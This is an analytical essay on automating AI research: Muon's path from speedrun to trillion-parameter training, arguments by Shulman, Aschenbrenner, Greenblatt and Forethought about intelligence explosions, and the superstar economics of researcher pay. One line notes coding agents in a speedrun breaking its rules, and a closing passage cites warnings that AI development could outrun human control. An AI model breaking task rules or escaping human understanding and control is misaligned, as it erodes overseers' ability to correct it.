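# How few people drive frontier AI algorithms, what they are paid, and what AI copies of them would change

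## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the best available level. Their models improve partly because the labs buy more computing power and partly because researchers find better ways to use it. People in the field often credit those better methods to a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies, which pay them extraordinarily well. Some writers infer that if an AI system could do these researchers' work, a lab could run thousands of copies of it at once, and AI development would speed up, perhaps by a lot.

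Whether that follows depends a good deal on what the work involves. Researchers at a frontier lab propose changes to how a model learns, test them on small models, and then deal with the problems that appear in larger ones. A change may affect the model's internal design, the text it learns from, or the procedure that corrects it after a mistake. Muon, a correction procedure that a group of programmers published in 2024, is a good example because much of its history is public.

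### One improvement, from idea to large run

A language model consists mostly of matrices, or rectangular grids of numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers (the model's parameters). The model predicts missing words in a batch of text, and a program called the optimizer then adjusts each number slightly in the direction that should improve the predictions. For more than a decade the usual optimizer has been Adam or its close variant AdamW. Many people have tried to replace it. The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) quotes the researcher Michael Crawshaw, who describes the result as a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses."

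Adam treats a matrix as one long list of numbers, while Muon, developed by Keller Jordan and his collaborators, takes into account where each number sits in the grid. The proposed change to a matrix, M, can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and Σ holds the strength of the change along each of them. Muon drops Σ and applies UVᵀ, so even if M is a hundred times stronger along one direction than another, the matrix changes equally along both. This keeps a few dominant directions from taking up most of the training. Computing UVᵀ exactly is slow on AI chips, so Muon approximates it by applying a polynomial a few times, which the chips can do quickly.

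The first trials of Muon were small. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Muon optimizer* that it improved sample efficiency by over 30% (the model learns as much from less text) for under 3% more running time. They tested it mainly in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public race to train a small language model to a fixed standard. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* that the race uses a model of 124 million parameters, one machine with eight chips, and a target error score on text held back from training. The record fell from 45 minutes in mid-2024 to under 3 minutes by May 2025, and they single out Muon as the most notable invention to come out of the race. Muon accounted for only part of that gain; Jordan and colleagues report that it made the record at the time 1.35 times faster. Jordan, whom the blogger varunneal quotes as saying "I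 only trust speedruns," thinks this sort of evidence beats a paper full of good-looking results.

But a speedrun tests an idea at one very small size, and Muon's advantage began to shrink at larger sizes. PyTorch, which develops a popular machine-learning library, puts the speed gain over AdamW at 35% in the speedrun and about 25% on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025) reports the same problem at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. Some of the numbers inside the company's models grew beyond the range that the chips' number format represents precisely. To counter this, the team added weight decay, a standard technique from AdamW that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. They also found that the size of Muon's steps depended on the shape of the matrix, and rescaled the steps to even them out.

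With both repairs in place, they trained models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted curves to the results. Muon reached the same error as AdamW with about 52% of the computation. They had searched for AdamW's best settings and reused them for Muon, so the comparison is unlikely to have favored Muon. The two fitted curves converge very slightly as computation grows, so the saving may be smaller at larger sizes.

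Next they trained two 16-billion-parameter models that differed only in the optimizer. After 1.2 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the Muon model scored 37.2 on HumanEval, a coding test, while the other model scored 29.3. Their scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, were nearly equal, at 60.4 for the Muon model and 60.2 for the other. The Muon model did slightly worse on one set of reasoning problems.

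*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on a model of about a trillion parameters, describes another failure that appeared at larger scale. In such models, scores known as attention logits determine how much each word draws on every other word. In a trial at 53 billion parameters, the largest of these scores exceeded 1,000, a level that often destabilises training. The team's fix checks the largest score in each attention unit after every update and, if it is above 100, shrinks the matrices that produce it by just enough to bring it back to 100. For a score of 400, for instance, it halves each of the two matrices that are multiplied together to give the score. The team then trained the full model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any spikes in its error.

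That model had over 8,000 times as many parameters as the one in the speedrun, and Muon went from one to the other in about a year. Other large models have used it since. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW on models of 30 and 72 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* lists Muon as the optimizer for the model of the same name, one of the larger Chinese models. Jordan now works at OpenAI.

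### The terms

*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets the same computing power produce a more capable model, or less computing power produce an equal one. For example, Muon needs 52% of the computation that AdamW does, so a lab that switches to it can train as if it had about 1.9 times as many chips. The research group Epoch AI guesses that improvements of all sorts cut the computation needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. The group also suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data, which makes "algorithmic" slightly misleading, though the term usually covers data as well.

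*Research labour* is the thinking, coding and judgement that go into finding better methods, whether people or AI supply it. Noticing that Adam ignores the shape of a matrix was research labour, and so was working out why the attention scores exploded. AI already supplies some of it. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had coding agents work on the speedrun while its staff mostly checked on them, stepping in when an agent broke the rules or kept trying one method.

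*Experiment compute* is the computing power used to test research ideas, rather than to train the final model or serve customers. Moonshot used it for its 53-billion-parameter trial, but not for the trillion-parameter run that produced its final model. Labs cannot skip such trials, because small tests can be misleading. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small tests can also make a good idea look useless. Training a model to reason at length before it answers would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, but it mattered a great deal for later models.

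*Research taste* is skill at judging which experiments are worth running. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) illustrates it with invented numbers. In its example, a lab can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets insights from two of them, and a star gets insights from three. Hiring more very good researchers does not help much, because they all get insights from the same two experiments.

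An *AI copy* is one running instance of an AI system able to do a researcher's work. Duplicating the software costs almost nothing, but running twice as many copies takes twice as many chips, so the supply of chips limits the number of copies. Experiments also need chips, so a lab has to divide its supply between running copies that think up ideas and testing those ideas.

### Four premises and a conclusion

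Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a version of the argument in 2023 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. In its general form it has four steps:

1. A small group of people produces most state-of-the-art methods for training AI.
2. The high pay of these people shows that their labour is scarce and valuable.
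3. A lab could copy an AI able to do their work for far less than they earn.
4. More labour of this kind would mean faster progress.

Therefore, copying such an AI would speed up AI development sharply.

Premises 1 and 3 are factual claims. The first can be checked roughly by counting the people who invent the methods that labs adopt. The third can be checked by comparing salaries with the price of chip time, once an AI can do the job (the premise does not assert that one already can). Muon's history gives premise 1 mixed support. Seven people are credited with the optimizer and 28 with the paper on making it work for larger models, so the group was small. But the optimizer was invented in an open contest, a Chinese company scaled it up, and mathematicians at the Flatiron Institute, part of a private foundation, later worked out the best polynomial for it. A count of the staff at the three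 best-known labs would miss most of these people.

One main objection, to premise 2, is that pay misstates ability. Employers may pay one researcher many times what they pay another who is nearly as good. If so, salaries exaggerate what a copy of the star would contribute. The other main objection, to premise 4, is that labs are short of experiments rather than people, so extra researchers of either sort would mostly wait for chips.

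Objections to premise 4 threaten the argument more than objections to premise 2. Somebody who gave up on pay as evidence could drop premise 2 and defend premise 4 on other grounds, such as how research output has responded to more researchers in the past. Without premise 4, the argument fails. Premise 4 also has to be true by a wide margin, because the conclusion includes the word "sharply." If ten times as many researchers sped up progress by only 20%, premise 4 would be true but the conclusion would be false.

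### The level of pay and the gap in pay

Two inferences that people draw from AI salaries are easy to confuse. The first uses the level of pay to estimate what one more researcher is worth. If a lab willingly pays an ordinary researcher $1 million a year, it presumably expects that person to add at least $1 million of value, given the colleagues and chips it already has. The second uses the pay gap between stars and everyone else to estimate how much better the stars are.

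In a lab where every researcher earns $2 million, pay is high but equal, so a copy of anyone there looks valuable and the choice of whom to copy hardly matters. In a lab where most researchers earn $200,000 and one earns $20 million, copying the highest-paid researcher would be worth far more than copying anyone else, if pay tracks ability. If it doesn't, the lab can learn little from the pay gap about whom to copy.

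Epoch AI argues that the pay gap is a poor guide to the gap in ability. When a researcher's work reaches a billion users through a single model, even a small edge is worth a fortune, and employers bid accordingly. A hundredfold gap in pay could therefore reflect a much smaller gap in ability, in which case a simulated star would speed up research only somewhat more than a simulated colleague. Epoch AI also doubts that people who expect an explosion in AI progress rely very much on the pay gap. That seems right, because an enormous number of copies of a merely competent researcher would support their argument nearly as well, provided that adding researchers speeds up progress at all.

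The level of pay has different weaknesses as evidence. A large salary pays partly for things that have little to do with research ability. A recruit may know the results of expensive experiments that a rival has run, or may spend most of the week managing other people. More important, a salary reflects the value of adding one more person to a team of the present size, so it is weak evidence about the value of adding the ten-thousandth.

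High salaries may not count against the objection that experiments are scarce. In the example of the ten experiments, that scarcity is why the star is worth a premium, since a lab that could run a thousand would care much less about choosing well. Suppose the lab with ten experiments replaces its very good researchers with AI copies of the star. It then gets insights from three experiments instead of two, a gain of 50%. Adding a thousand more copies would not raise the number above three if they all have the same taste and the lab can still run only ten experiments.

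## The case that copying scarce researchers would speed up progress

People who expect AI copies to speed up research usually begin with how few researchers there are. In his 2023 interview with Patel, Carl Shulman counted about a thousand people at DeepMind, a few hundred at OpenAI and fewer still at Anthropic. Including other companies' AI teams, he estimated thousands or tens of thousands. He wanted to count only people who develop new methods, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and not those who tidy up one company's data. The labs have grown a lot since then, but the argument depends only on the number of researchers being tiny compared with the number of chips.

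Factories were making tens of millions of advanced chips a year, and Shulman imagined each one running software as capable as a first-rate researcher. The software would work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a person. It would have read far more than anyone with a PhD and would stay on task better than all but the most driven people. He guessed that each chip would do the work of 40 or more existing workers, expanding the workforce from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. By that point, he said, the world would be "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion," a runaway process in which AI improves AI. He expected the speedup to start well before then, once AI contributed about as much to research as people did, even if it was worse than them at parts of the job.

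### What a chip could earn

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), Shulman compared wages with chip prices. He said that millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour, and that some people, including new researchers at OpenAI, earn more than $1,000. Software can work all 8,760 hours in a year, which comes to $876,000 of labour at $100 an hour and almost $8.8 million at $1,000 an hour. The higher figure is close to the $10 million a year that he had suggested to Patel for a future chip.

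The chip he had in mind was Nvidia's H100, which then cost about $30,000. He thinks it performs roughly as many operations per second as a human brain. Software running on it around the clock, doing work worth $100 an hour, would earn back the chip's price in 300 hours, or twelve and a half days. At $1,000 an hour, it would earn enough to buy another chip every 30 hours, for as long as wages and chip prices stayed the same.

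Shulman expects chip prices to rise steeply if buyers rushed to get more chips, because somebody has to pay for new factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. It normally spreads the cost of that equipment over many years, and a customer who wanted far more chips at once would have to pay it off much faster. Buyers could afford this because the chips would earn far more than they cost. Even at ten times the price, a chip doing $1,000-an-hour work would pay for itself in 300 hours.

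The introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview concludes that wages this high would quickly take the supply of outstanding AI researchers from 10,000 to 10 million or more. Supply could grow this fast because a lab trains an AI system only once, however many copies it runs, whereas every human researcher needs decades of education. The highest-paid work would also attract chips first. In the interview, Shulman imagines the world adding 10 million H100s a year, or roughly 10 million brains' worth of computation. That is very little compared with eight billion human brains but a thousandfold increase on 10,000 researchers, so AI research could change enormously before the wider economy did.

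Much of this depends on one chip replacing one worker. Shulman notes that a single H100 has too little memory to hold a brain-sized model. In practice, a thousand chips might share one model and run it thousands of times as often as a brain runs. The average could still be one worker per chip, but only if the software is about as efficient as a brain. If each worker instead tied up a thousand chips, those chips would cost $30 million. At $1,000 an hour, they would pay back their cost in almost three and a half years, which would make them an ordinary investment. At $100 an hour, payback would take 34 years, too long to justify buying them.

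Shulman also has to explain why computers haven't already had this effect. They now do billions of times as much arithmetic as clerks once did by hand, but that arithmetic doesn't earn billions of times the clerks' wages, because the other things needed to make use of it didn't grow as fast. He estimates that each doubling of computing has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling, and he expects that fraction to rise to one or more as AI learns to do whole jobs. This seems right if the AI does the whole job, but copies that could write code and not choose experiments would be limited, as arithmetic was, by the work they couldn't do.

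### A hundred million automated researchers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the boldest version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected 100 million automated researchers, each working at 100 times human speed, soon after AI began to automate AI research. The leading lab at the time had a few hundred people doing this research.

He predicted a much smaller speedup than those numbers might suggest. He estimated that better algorithms had been raising the efficiency of training about threefold a year, which compounds to roughly 100,000-fold over a decade. He thought the automated researchers could find a decade's worth of such improvements in one year, a tenfold speedup from what he conservatively counted as a millionfold increase in research effort. If every tenfold increase in effort raised the pace by the same proportion, each would have to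 raise it by only 47%. His forecast could therefore hold even if much of the added labour were wasted, but not if there were a hard limit on progress, such as a lab being able to run only ten experiments however many researchers it has.

Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine 100 million copies of Alec Radford, a researcher then at OpenAI who was behind many of its most important advances. He believes just about every researcher there would agree that even ten Radfords could very quickly solve many of the company's problems. Ten copies would all share one person's research taste, but he expects copies to have other advantages. A lab could teach one copy how its systems work and then replicate it, instead of training each new hire. The copies could share what they learn almost directly, and could spend the equivalent of decades checking code for mistakes.

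Aschenbrenner considers the shortage of experiment compute the most important obstacle, and he concedes that it rules out anything like a millionfold speedup. But he claims that automated researchers would get at least ten times as much out of the same chips. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding careless bugs, getting things right the first time and running only informative experiments should cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. An intern at a lab told him about repeatedly proposing experiments to a senior researcher, who could usually predict the results without running them. Aschenbrenner thinks a model could acquire this judgement by training on the outcomes of millions of experiments. The accounts from the labs are hearsay, and his idea about training is a guess, though a lab could test it.

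The counterargument he finds most compelling came from his friend James Bradbury. At least tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, but internal teams of perhaps a thousand people across all the labs produce most of the progress at the frontier. If more research labour would speed things up so much, we would expect the academics to contribute more. Bradbury thinks a shortage of chips holds them back.

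Aschenbrenner answers that only thousands of academics belong in the same class as lab researchers. Until recently, most of them weren't working on language models. Those who did lacked the labs' private knowledge of how to train large models, so they often compared a new idea with a badly tuned version of the old one, and nobody could tell whether the new one was better. Copies working inside a lab would have none of these handicaps. He adds that Google DeepMind is rumoured to have far more experiment compute than OpenAI but has not pulled far ahead in algorithms.

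These replies weaken Bradbury's comparison, because academics differ from lab staff in so many ways that their record is weak evidence about the effect of chips in particular. But the replies don't show that chips are unimportant, and the DeepMind example depends on a rumour being true. Muon's history partly supports each side, since outsiders with very little compute invented it but only a company with far more could make it work at scale.

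Aschenbrenner thought that models of 2026 or 2027 might be early versions of an automated researcher, that removing their remaining weaknesses would take another year or two, and that the tenfold speedup would arrive by 2028.

### The slow corporations

Aschenbrenner's argument asks readers to imagine an enormous increase in research labour, and most people have no feel for what that would do. In 2025 Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, tried to get around this by asking about a decrease instead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, did most of the writing, with help from the forecaster Eli Lifland. They describe three imaginary companies:

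| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of today's frontier labs | The mix a frontier lab would have after expanding quickly | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

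NormalCorp is a frontier lab of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same lab after it has automated its research, with 200,000 copies of the best researchers running at 50 times human speed. One calendar year feels like 50 years to the copies, so each chip seems 50 times slower to them. The table therefore lists the lab's 10 million chips as 200,000. All three companies can do the same total amount of computation and differ only in how much research labour they have to direct it.

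SlowCorp has only 800 staff, none of them above today's median, and they have one week to plan, run and interpret experiments on 500 million chips. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks, to match SlowCorp's entire output. If so, cutting the labour while keeping the compute makes research at least ten times slower.

He then compares NormalCorp with AutomatedCorp. Working time again increases 50-fold, as it did between SlowCorp and NormalCorp, but staff also increases 50-fold instead of fivefold. If the smaller increase makes a tenfold difference to progress, the larger one should make at least roughly a tenfold difference too, and his best guess is about twentyfold. He is arguing against the view that compute limits progress so tightly that extra labour would hardly help. That view implies that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp,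 which few people find plausible.

Greenblatt lists several ways in which the two steps might differ. The most obvious is the parallelisation penalty, which is the output lost when many researchers work at once and duplicate each other's work or wait for one another. This penalty presumably gets worse as a company grows, and he chose his staff numbers to allow for that. If output rises with the number of staff to the power 0.7 in the smaller company, five times the staff produces about three times the output. If the power drops to 0.3 in the larger company, it takes about 50 times the staff to get the same increase.

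Another possible difference is that labs today may have settled on a sensible balance between staff and chips, so any large change to it might help less than expected. A farmer would lose most of a wheat crop with a hundredth of the usual water, but would gain very little from a hundred times the usual amount. Greenblatt doubts that research is so finely balanced. Compute for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years, and the field kept making progress throughout. He also points out that labs couldn't have bought much faster or better employees at any price, so today's balance partly reflects what was available to buy.

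Greenblatt also gives a more philosophical reply, asking readers to imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people do, have only median researchers, and own the same computers. If they ran the same thought experiment about themselves, the faster company they imagined would be like humanity. Some of them would wrongly insist that faster thinkers would soon run out of useful things to do with the chips. Greenblatt says people should not assume they are better placed than the aliens without evidence that returns to research labour drop off right around the human level.

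A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected to using the field's past growth in compute as evidence. The commenter argued that progress is limited by the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, rather than by total compute. The commenter added that labs bought more chips but also trained larger models, so this number did not rise much, and the last decade is little evidence of what happens when such experiments are scarce. Greenblatt replied that he didn't fully understand the view, but that it seems to imply that lessons from smaller experiments don't carry over to larger models, which he finds a bit implausible. The commenter thought this quite plausible, and cited tool use and long reasoning as methods that tests on very small models would have missed.

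Greenblatt also answered that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model, which I find a stronger argument than his appeal to smaller experiments. If its final training run were perhaps 1,000 times smaller, the company could run many experiments at close to that size. He estimates that this would set the company back by a bit over four years of algorithmic progress, which it would soon recover if it were moving 20 times faster. The commenter accepted that this strategy was plausible.

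Another commenter argued that SlowCorp would flounder largely because its methods were developed for a different ratio of people to chips. It has 625,000 chips for every researcher, and no lab today would know what to do with that many. An ordinary large training run takes longer than SlowCorp's one week, so the company couldn't finish one. A fairer comparison would use a SlowCorp from a world that had always had few researchers and abundant chips. Researchers there would have automated the routine tuning of experiments long ago and learned to finish training runs in a day. The commenter agreed that this company would still be slower than NormalCorp, but had no idea by how much.

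This is probably the most damaging objection, because it undermines the intuition the argument depends on. Some of SlowCorp's trouble comes from being put in an unfamiliar situation, and AutomatedCorp gets no corresponding benefit. The objection doesn't change the direction of the effect, but it removes much of the support for the tenfold figure.

A commenter with a milder criticism expected a tenfold speedup rather than a twentyfold one, because a thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt agreed that the penalty for working in parallel could be large, but noted that the copies are also 50 times faster. Even if output rose only with the number of workers to the power 0.4, about the lowest exponent he had heard of, having 50 times as many workers would have the same effect as working about five times faster, on top of the copies'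 fiftyfold speed.

### Copies that make room for more copies

The slow-corporation comparison estimates the speedup at one moment, with a fixed number of copies, but the copies' own discoveries would change that number. If they find a way to run the same AI system with half the computation, the lab can run twice as many copies on the chips it already owns. Shulman stressed this in 2023 as the reason to care more about software than about chip design. He argued that better software can go onto every existing chip at once, while a better chip design helps only when new chips are made.

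*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, analyses this loop assuming that the supply of chips stays fixed. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a lab that has just finished training can use the same chips to run many copies. Forethought estimated that a lab could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of the frontier models of early 2025, and expected many millions within a few years. But it cautioned that the first systems able to do the whole job might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of a human expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Forethought expects the computation needed to fall quickly.

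More copies make discoveries faster, but discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. In a toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the next takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

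Now suppose that each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling needs three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. The third needs four and a half papers, which take four researchers a little over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so the times for all the doublings add up to eight months, by which point the toy model predicts infinite progress. In reality, physical limits would stop the growth at some point.

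Each time the software doubles, twice as many copies can work on the next doubling. Progress therefore accelerates if the next doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows if it takes more. Forethought expresses this with a number, r, which is how many times the software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, so with twice as many copies it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and progress continues at a steady exponential pace. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

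With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. If the first takes 30 days, the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100. With r at 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so the next four take about 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Even in the slower case, the first five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, take only about ten months. Forethought very roughly compares that improvement to a year of recent AI progress from all sources, including additional chips.

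Researchers can estimate r from the past by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research workforce grew. Shulman had made a similar comparison for computer chips. While computing per dollar rose a millionfold, or about 20 doublings, the workforce behind it grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, so computing per dollar doubled nearly five times for each doubling of the workforce. Forethought cites Epoch AI's estimate that r is 1.4 for image recognition software, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. These figures mostly leave out new abilities and improvements made after training. Allowing for those, Forethought guesses that r is between 1 and 4.

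But those estimates come from decades when researchers had more chips to experiment with every year, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the additional chips. Forethought therefore lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a lab whose supply of chips has stopped growing. The critical value of 1 lies well inside that range, so the evidence doesn't settle whether the loop would accelerate or fade. Forethought concludes that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody acts to prevent it, and that nobody can be confident either way.

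An r above 1 isn't enough either. The AI has to do the whole job, or the people who do the rest will slow it down. And r has to stay above 1 as the software approaches its limits, and nobody knows how far away those are. Training a new frontier model also takes months, which would make it hard for the software to double every week. Forethought argues that a lab could use part of each gain to shorten training. If its methods became 30 times more efficient, for instance, it could train a model with ten times as much effective computation in a third of the time. Forethought thinks training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

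Shulman's version of the case compared wages with chip prices, but the current version doesn't rely on the premise about pay. Forethought's calculation doesn't use pay, and Greenblatt and Lifland mention it mainly to say that money can't buy employees who work much faster. Both analyses consider what extra labour would achieve at a lab that has already automated its research but has a limited supply of chips. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence have publicly backed a joint statement that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It describes the size of the resulting speedup as hard to predict, but warns of a real risk that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control it.

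## The case that star pay reflects the market more than ability

People of nearly equal ability can earn very different amounts, as the economist Sherwin Rosen explained in his 1981 paper "The Economics of Superstars." By Epoch AI's rough estimates, stars at frontier labs earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues and perhaps a hundred times as much as a postdoc. Aschenbrenner's image of 100 million Alec Radfords is striking partly because one Radford seems to be worth so many ordinary researchers, but the pay gap doesn't by itself show that he is.

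### Rosen's two conditions

Rosen noticed that the top comedians and classical musicians earned far more than those just below them, although most of the audience could hardly tell the difference. *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (Clement, 2002) recounts that the standard theory of competition explained little of this, because it assumes that rival sellers offer virtually identical products. Rosen's explanation, now known as the superstar effect, requires two conditions.

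One reason stars earn so much is that a single person's work can reach a huge market. Before the phonograph, a town's best singer faced little competition from better singers elsewhere. Afterwards, anyone with a record player could listen to Enrico Caruso. If a million listeners each like Caruso slightly better, that preference is worth a great deal of money. A slightly better plumber can't profit in the same way, because plumbers can fix only one sink at a time. US labour statistics that Epoch AI cites fit this pattern. Actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while for truck drivers the ratio is only 1.4.

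The other condition is that several lesser performers cannot replace a better one. In Rosen's words, "a succession of mediocre singers does not add up to a single outstanding performance." If it did, concert halls would book several cheap singers instead of one expensive one, and no star could charge more than those singers' combined fees.

The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine later argued that superstars would emerge even without monopoly power. In their model, cheaper copying of recordings at first raises every performer's earnings at the same rate. As copying gets even cheaper, the best performer takes over the whole market and the least efficient ones drop out. The gap in pay therefore widens even if nobody's skill changes.

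How small could the difference in talent be? Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, worked this out for the chief executives of large American companies. They assumed that a better executive raises the value of any company by the same percentage, so the largest companies will pay the most for talent. In the simplest version of their model,

w′(n) = C × S(n) × T′(n)

Here n is an executive's rank, w is pay, S is the size of the company, T is talent, and C is how strongly talent affects the company's earnings. The step in pay from one rank to the next equals the step in talent multiplied by S and C, so when companies are very large, small differences in talent produce large differences in pay. Gabaix and Landier estimated that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a company's value by only 0.016%, yet the best is paid over 500% more.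 At a company worth $500 billion, 0.016% is $80 million.

That figure comes from fitting the model to actual pay and company values, on the assumption that companies compete for talent. Nobody measured the executives' talent directly. So the result shows that a tiny gap in ability is enough to explain a large gap in pay, but not that the gap in ability is tiny.

### A tenth better, a hundred times the pay

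Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay on superstar researchers, argues that AI research meets both of Rosen's conditions. One researcher's improvement can reach almost a billion ChatGPT users at once. And labs can run only so many experiments, so if they need someone who knows which ones to run, two very good researchers can't replace one with exceptional judgement.

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute. Many researchers could find a way to save 10% of it, or $1 billion. One researcher could save 11%, or $1.1 billion. That person is only a tenth better than the others but is worth $100 million a year more to the lab.

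A researcher who is a tenth better than a colleague can earn far more than a tenth extra, because many people can deliver the 10% saving. If the lab can hire any of them for $1 million, it has no reason to pay more, even though the saving is worth $1 billion. A researcher who can save 11% is worth another $100 million to the lab, so it would pay that person up to $101 million. If a rival of similar size were bidding, it might have to pay that much, which is 101 times the colleague's pay.

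This works only if the others would all find the same 10% saving. If two of them would find different savings, the lab could hire both for $2 million instead of the star and save nearly twice as much.

The size of the budget matters just as much. With a $100 million compute budget, the extra 1% would be worth $1 million, and the lab would pay the star at most $2 million, twice what a colleague earns. With a $1 billion budget, it would pay at most $11 million. A researcher's pay could therefore rise about fiftyfold as budgets grew, with no change in ability. Gabaix and Landier make a similar argument about chief executives, whose pay rose sixfold between 1980 and 2003, as did the market value of large companies.

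People at the labs reason this way. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a July 2025 interview (*Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, 2025) that making its models even 1% or 5% more efficient to run would be worth an incredible amount of money. He called $100 million over four years "pretty cheap" by comparison. That is $25 million a year, which a 1% saving would cover if the lab spent at least $2.5 billion a year running its models. A 5% saving would cover it at $500 million. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told The Information that his spending on recruiting researchers was "still quite small compared to the overall investment" in data centers.

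The economist Avi Goldfarb made a similar point in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*. He said that someone who could raise numbers like Meta's $62.4 billion profit for 2024 by 10% would be underpaid at $100 million. But he added that nobody knows how transformational AI will be, so it isn't obvious whether these researchers earn too much or too little.

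All of these calculations estimate what an improvement is worth. They justify a premium for a particular researcher only if a cheaper one wouldn't have found the same improvement, and neither Mann nor Zuckerberg offers evidence of that.

Ho uses an example to try to explain why a lab wouldn't hire a cheaper researcher instead of a star. Out of ten experiments, the star learns from three and a very good colleague learns from two. The colleague would need about 15 experiments to get a third insight. If each experiment tied up chips worth $200 million, the star would save the lab from buying another $1 billion of chips.

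Ho's argument is weakest in assuming that very good researchers all learn from the same two experiments. He concedes in a footnote that real researchers differ somewhat in how they think. If one very good researcher learned from the first and second experiments and another from the third and fourth, together they would get four insights, one more than the star. A lab could then make up for a lack of stars by hiring people who think differently from one another.

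### What else the money buys

Some of a star's pay may have nothing to do with research ability. Labs also pay for what a recruit knows about a rival, for instance, or to keep the recruit from working for one. An AI copy of the researcher would provide only some of these benefits.

Ho gives the race between labs as one reason star pay is so high. If the first lab to automate a large share of human work could earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, even a tiny increase in a lab's chance of being first would be worth a lot. An extra 1-in-10,000 chance of winning $10 trillion is worth $1 billion. Ho compares this to high-frequency trading, where firms spend huge sums to trade slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society. Goldfarb is less sure that AI is this kind of race, because business, unlike a sports league, can have many winners. If several labs can prosper at once, being slightly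 ahead is worth much less.

Labs also pay for knowledge of their rivals' results. Chinese recruiters and researchers call this the "recipe," according to Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on the hiring war among Chinese AI companies. A recipe includes the model's size, its mix of training data, the order of its training stages, various tricks, and knowledge of what failed. A full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more, so hiring someone who already knows the result can be a bargain. In 2024 ByteDance hired Zhou Chang, who had worked on Alibaba's models for images and other media, and soon made a breakthrough in that area.

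The report compares these researchers to chefs. A restaurant looks strong while only its chefs know how to make a dish, but once one of them leaves, many restaurants can serve it. Some of the knowledge spreads even earlier, because candidates describe their team's methods in job interviews. A lab that hires someone for a rival's methods may catch up, but it learns only what the rival already knew. An AI copy with a star's ability but no inside knowledge of other labs wouldn't help a lab catch up in this way.

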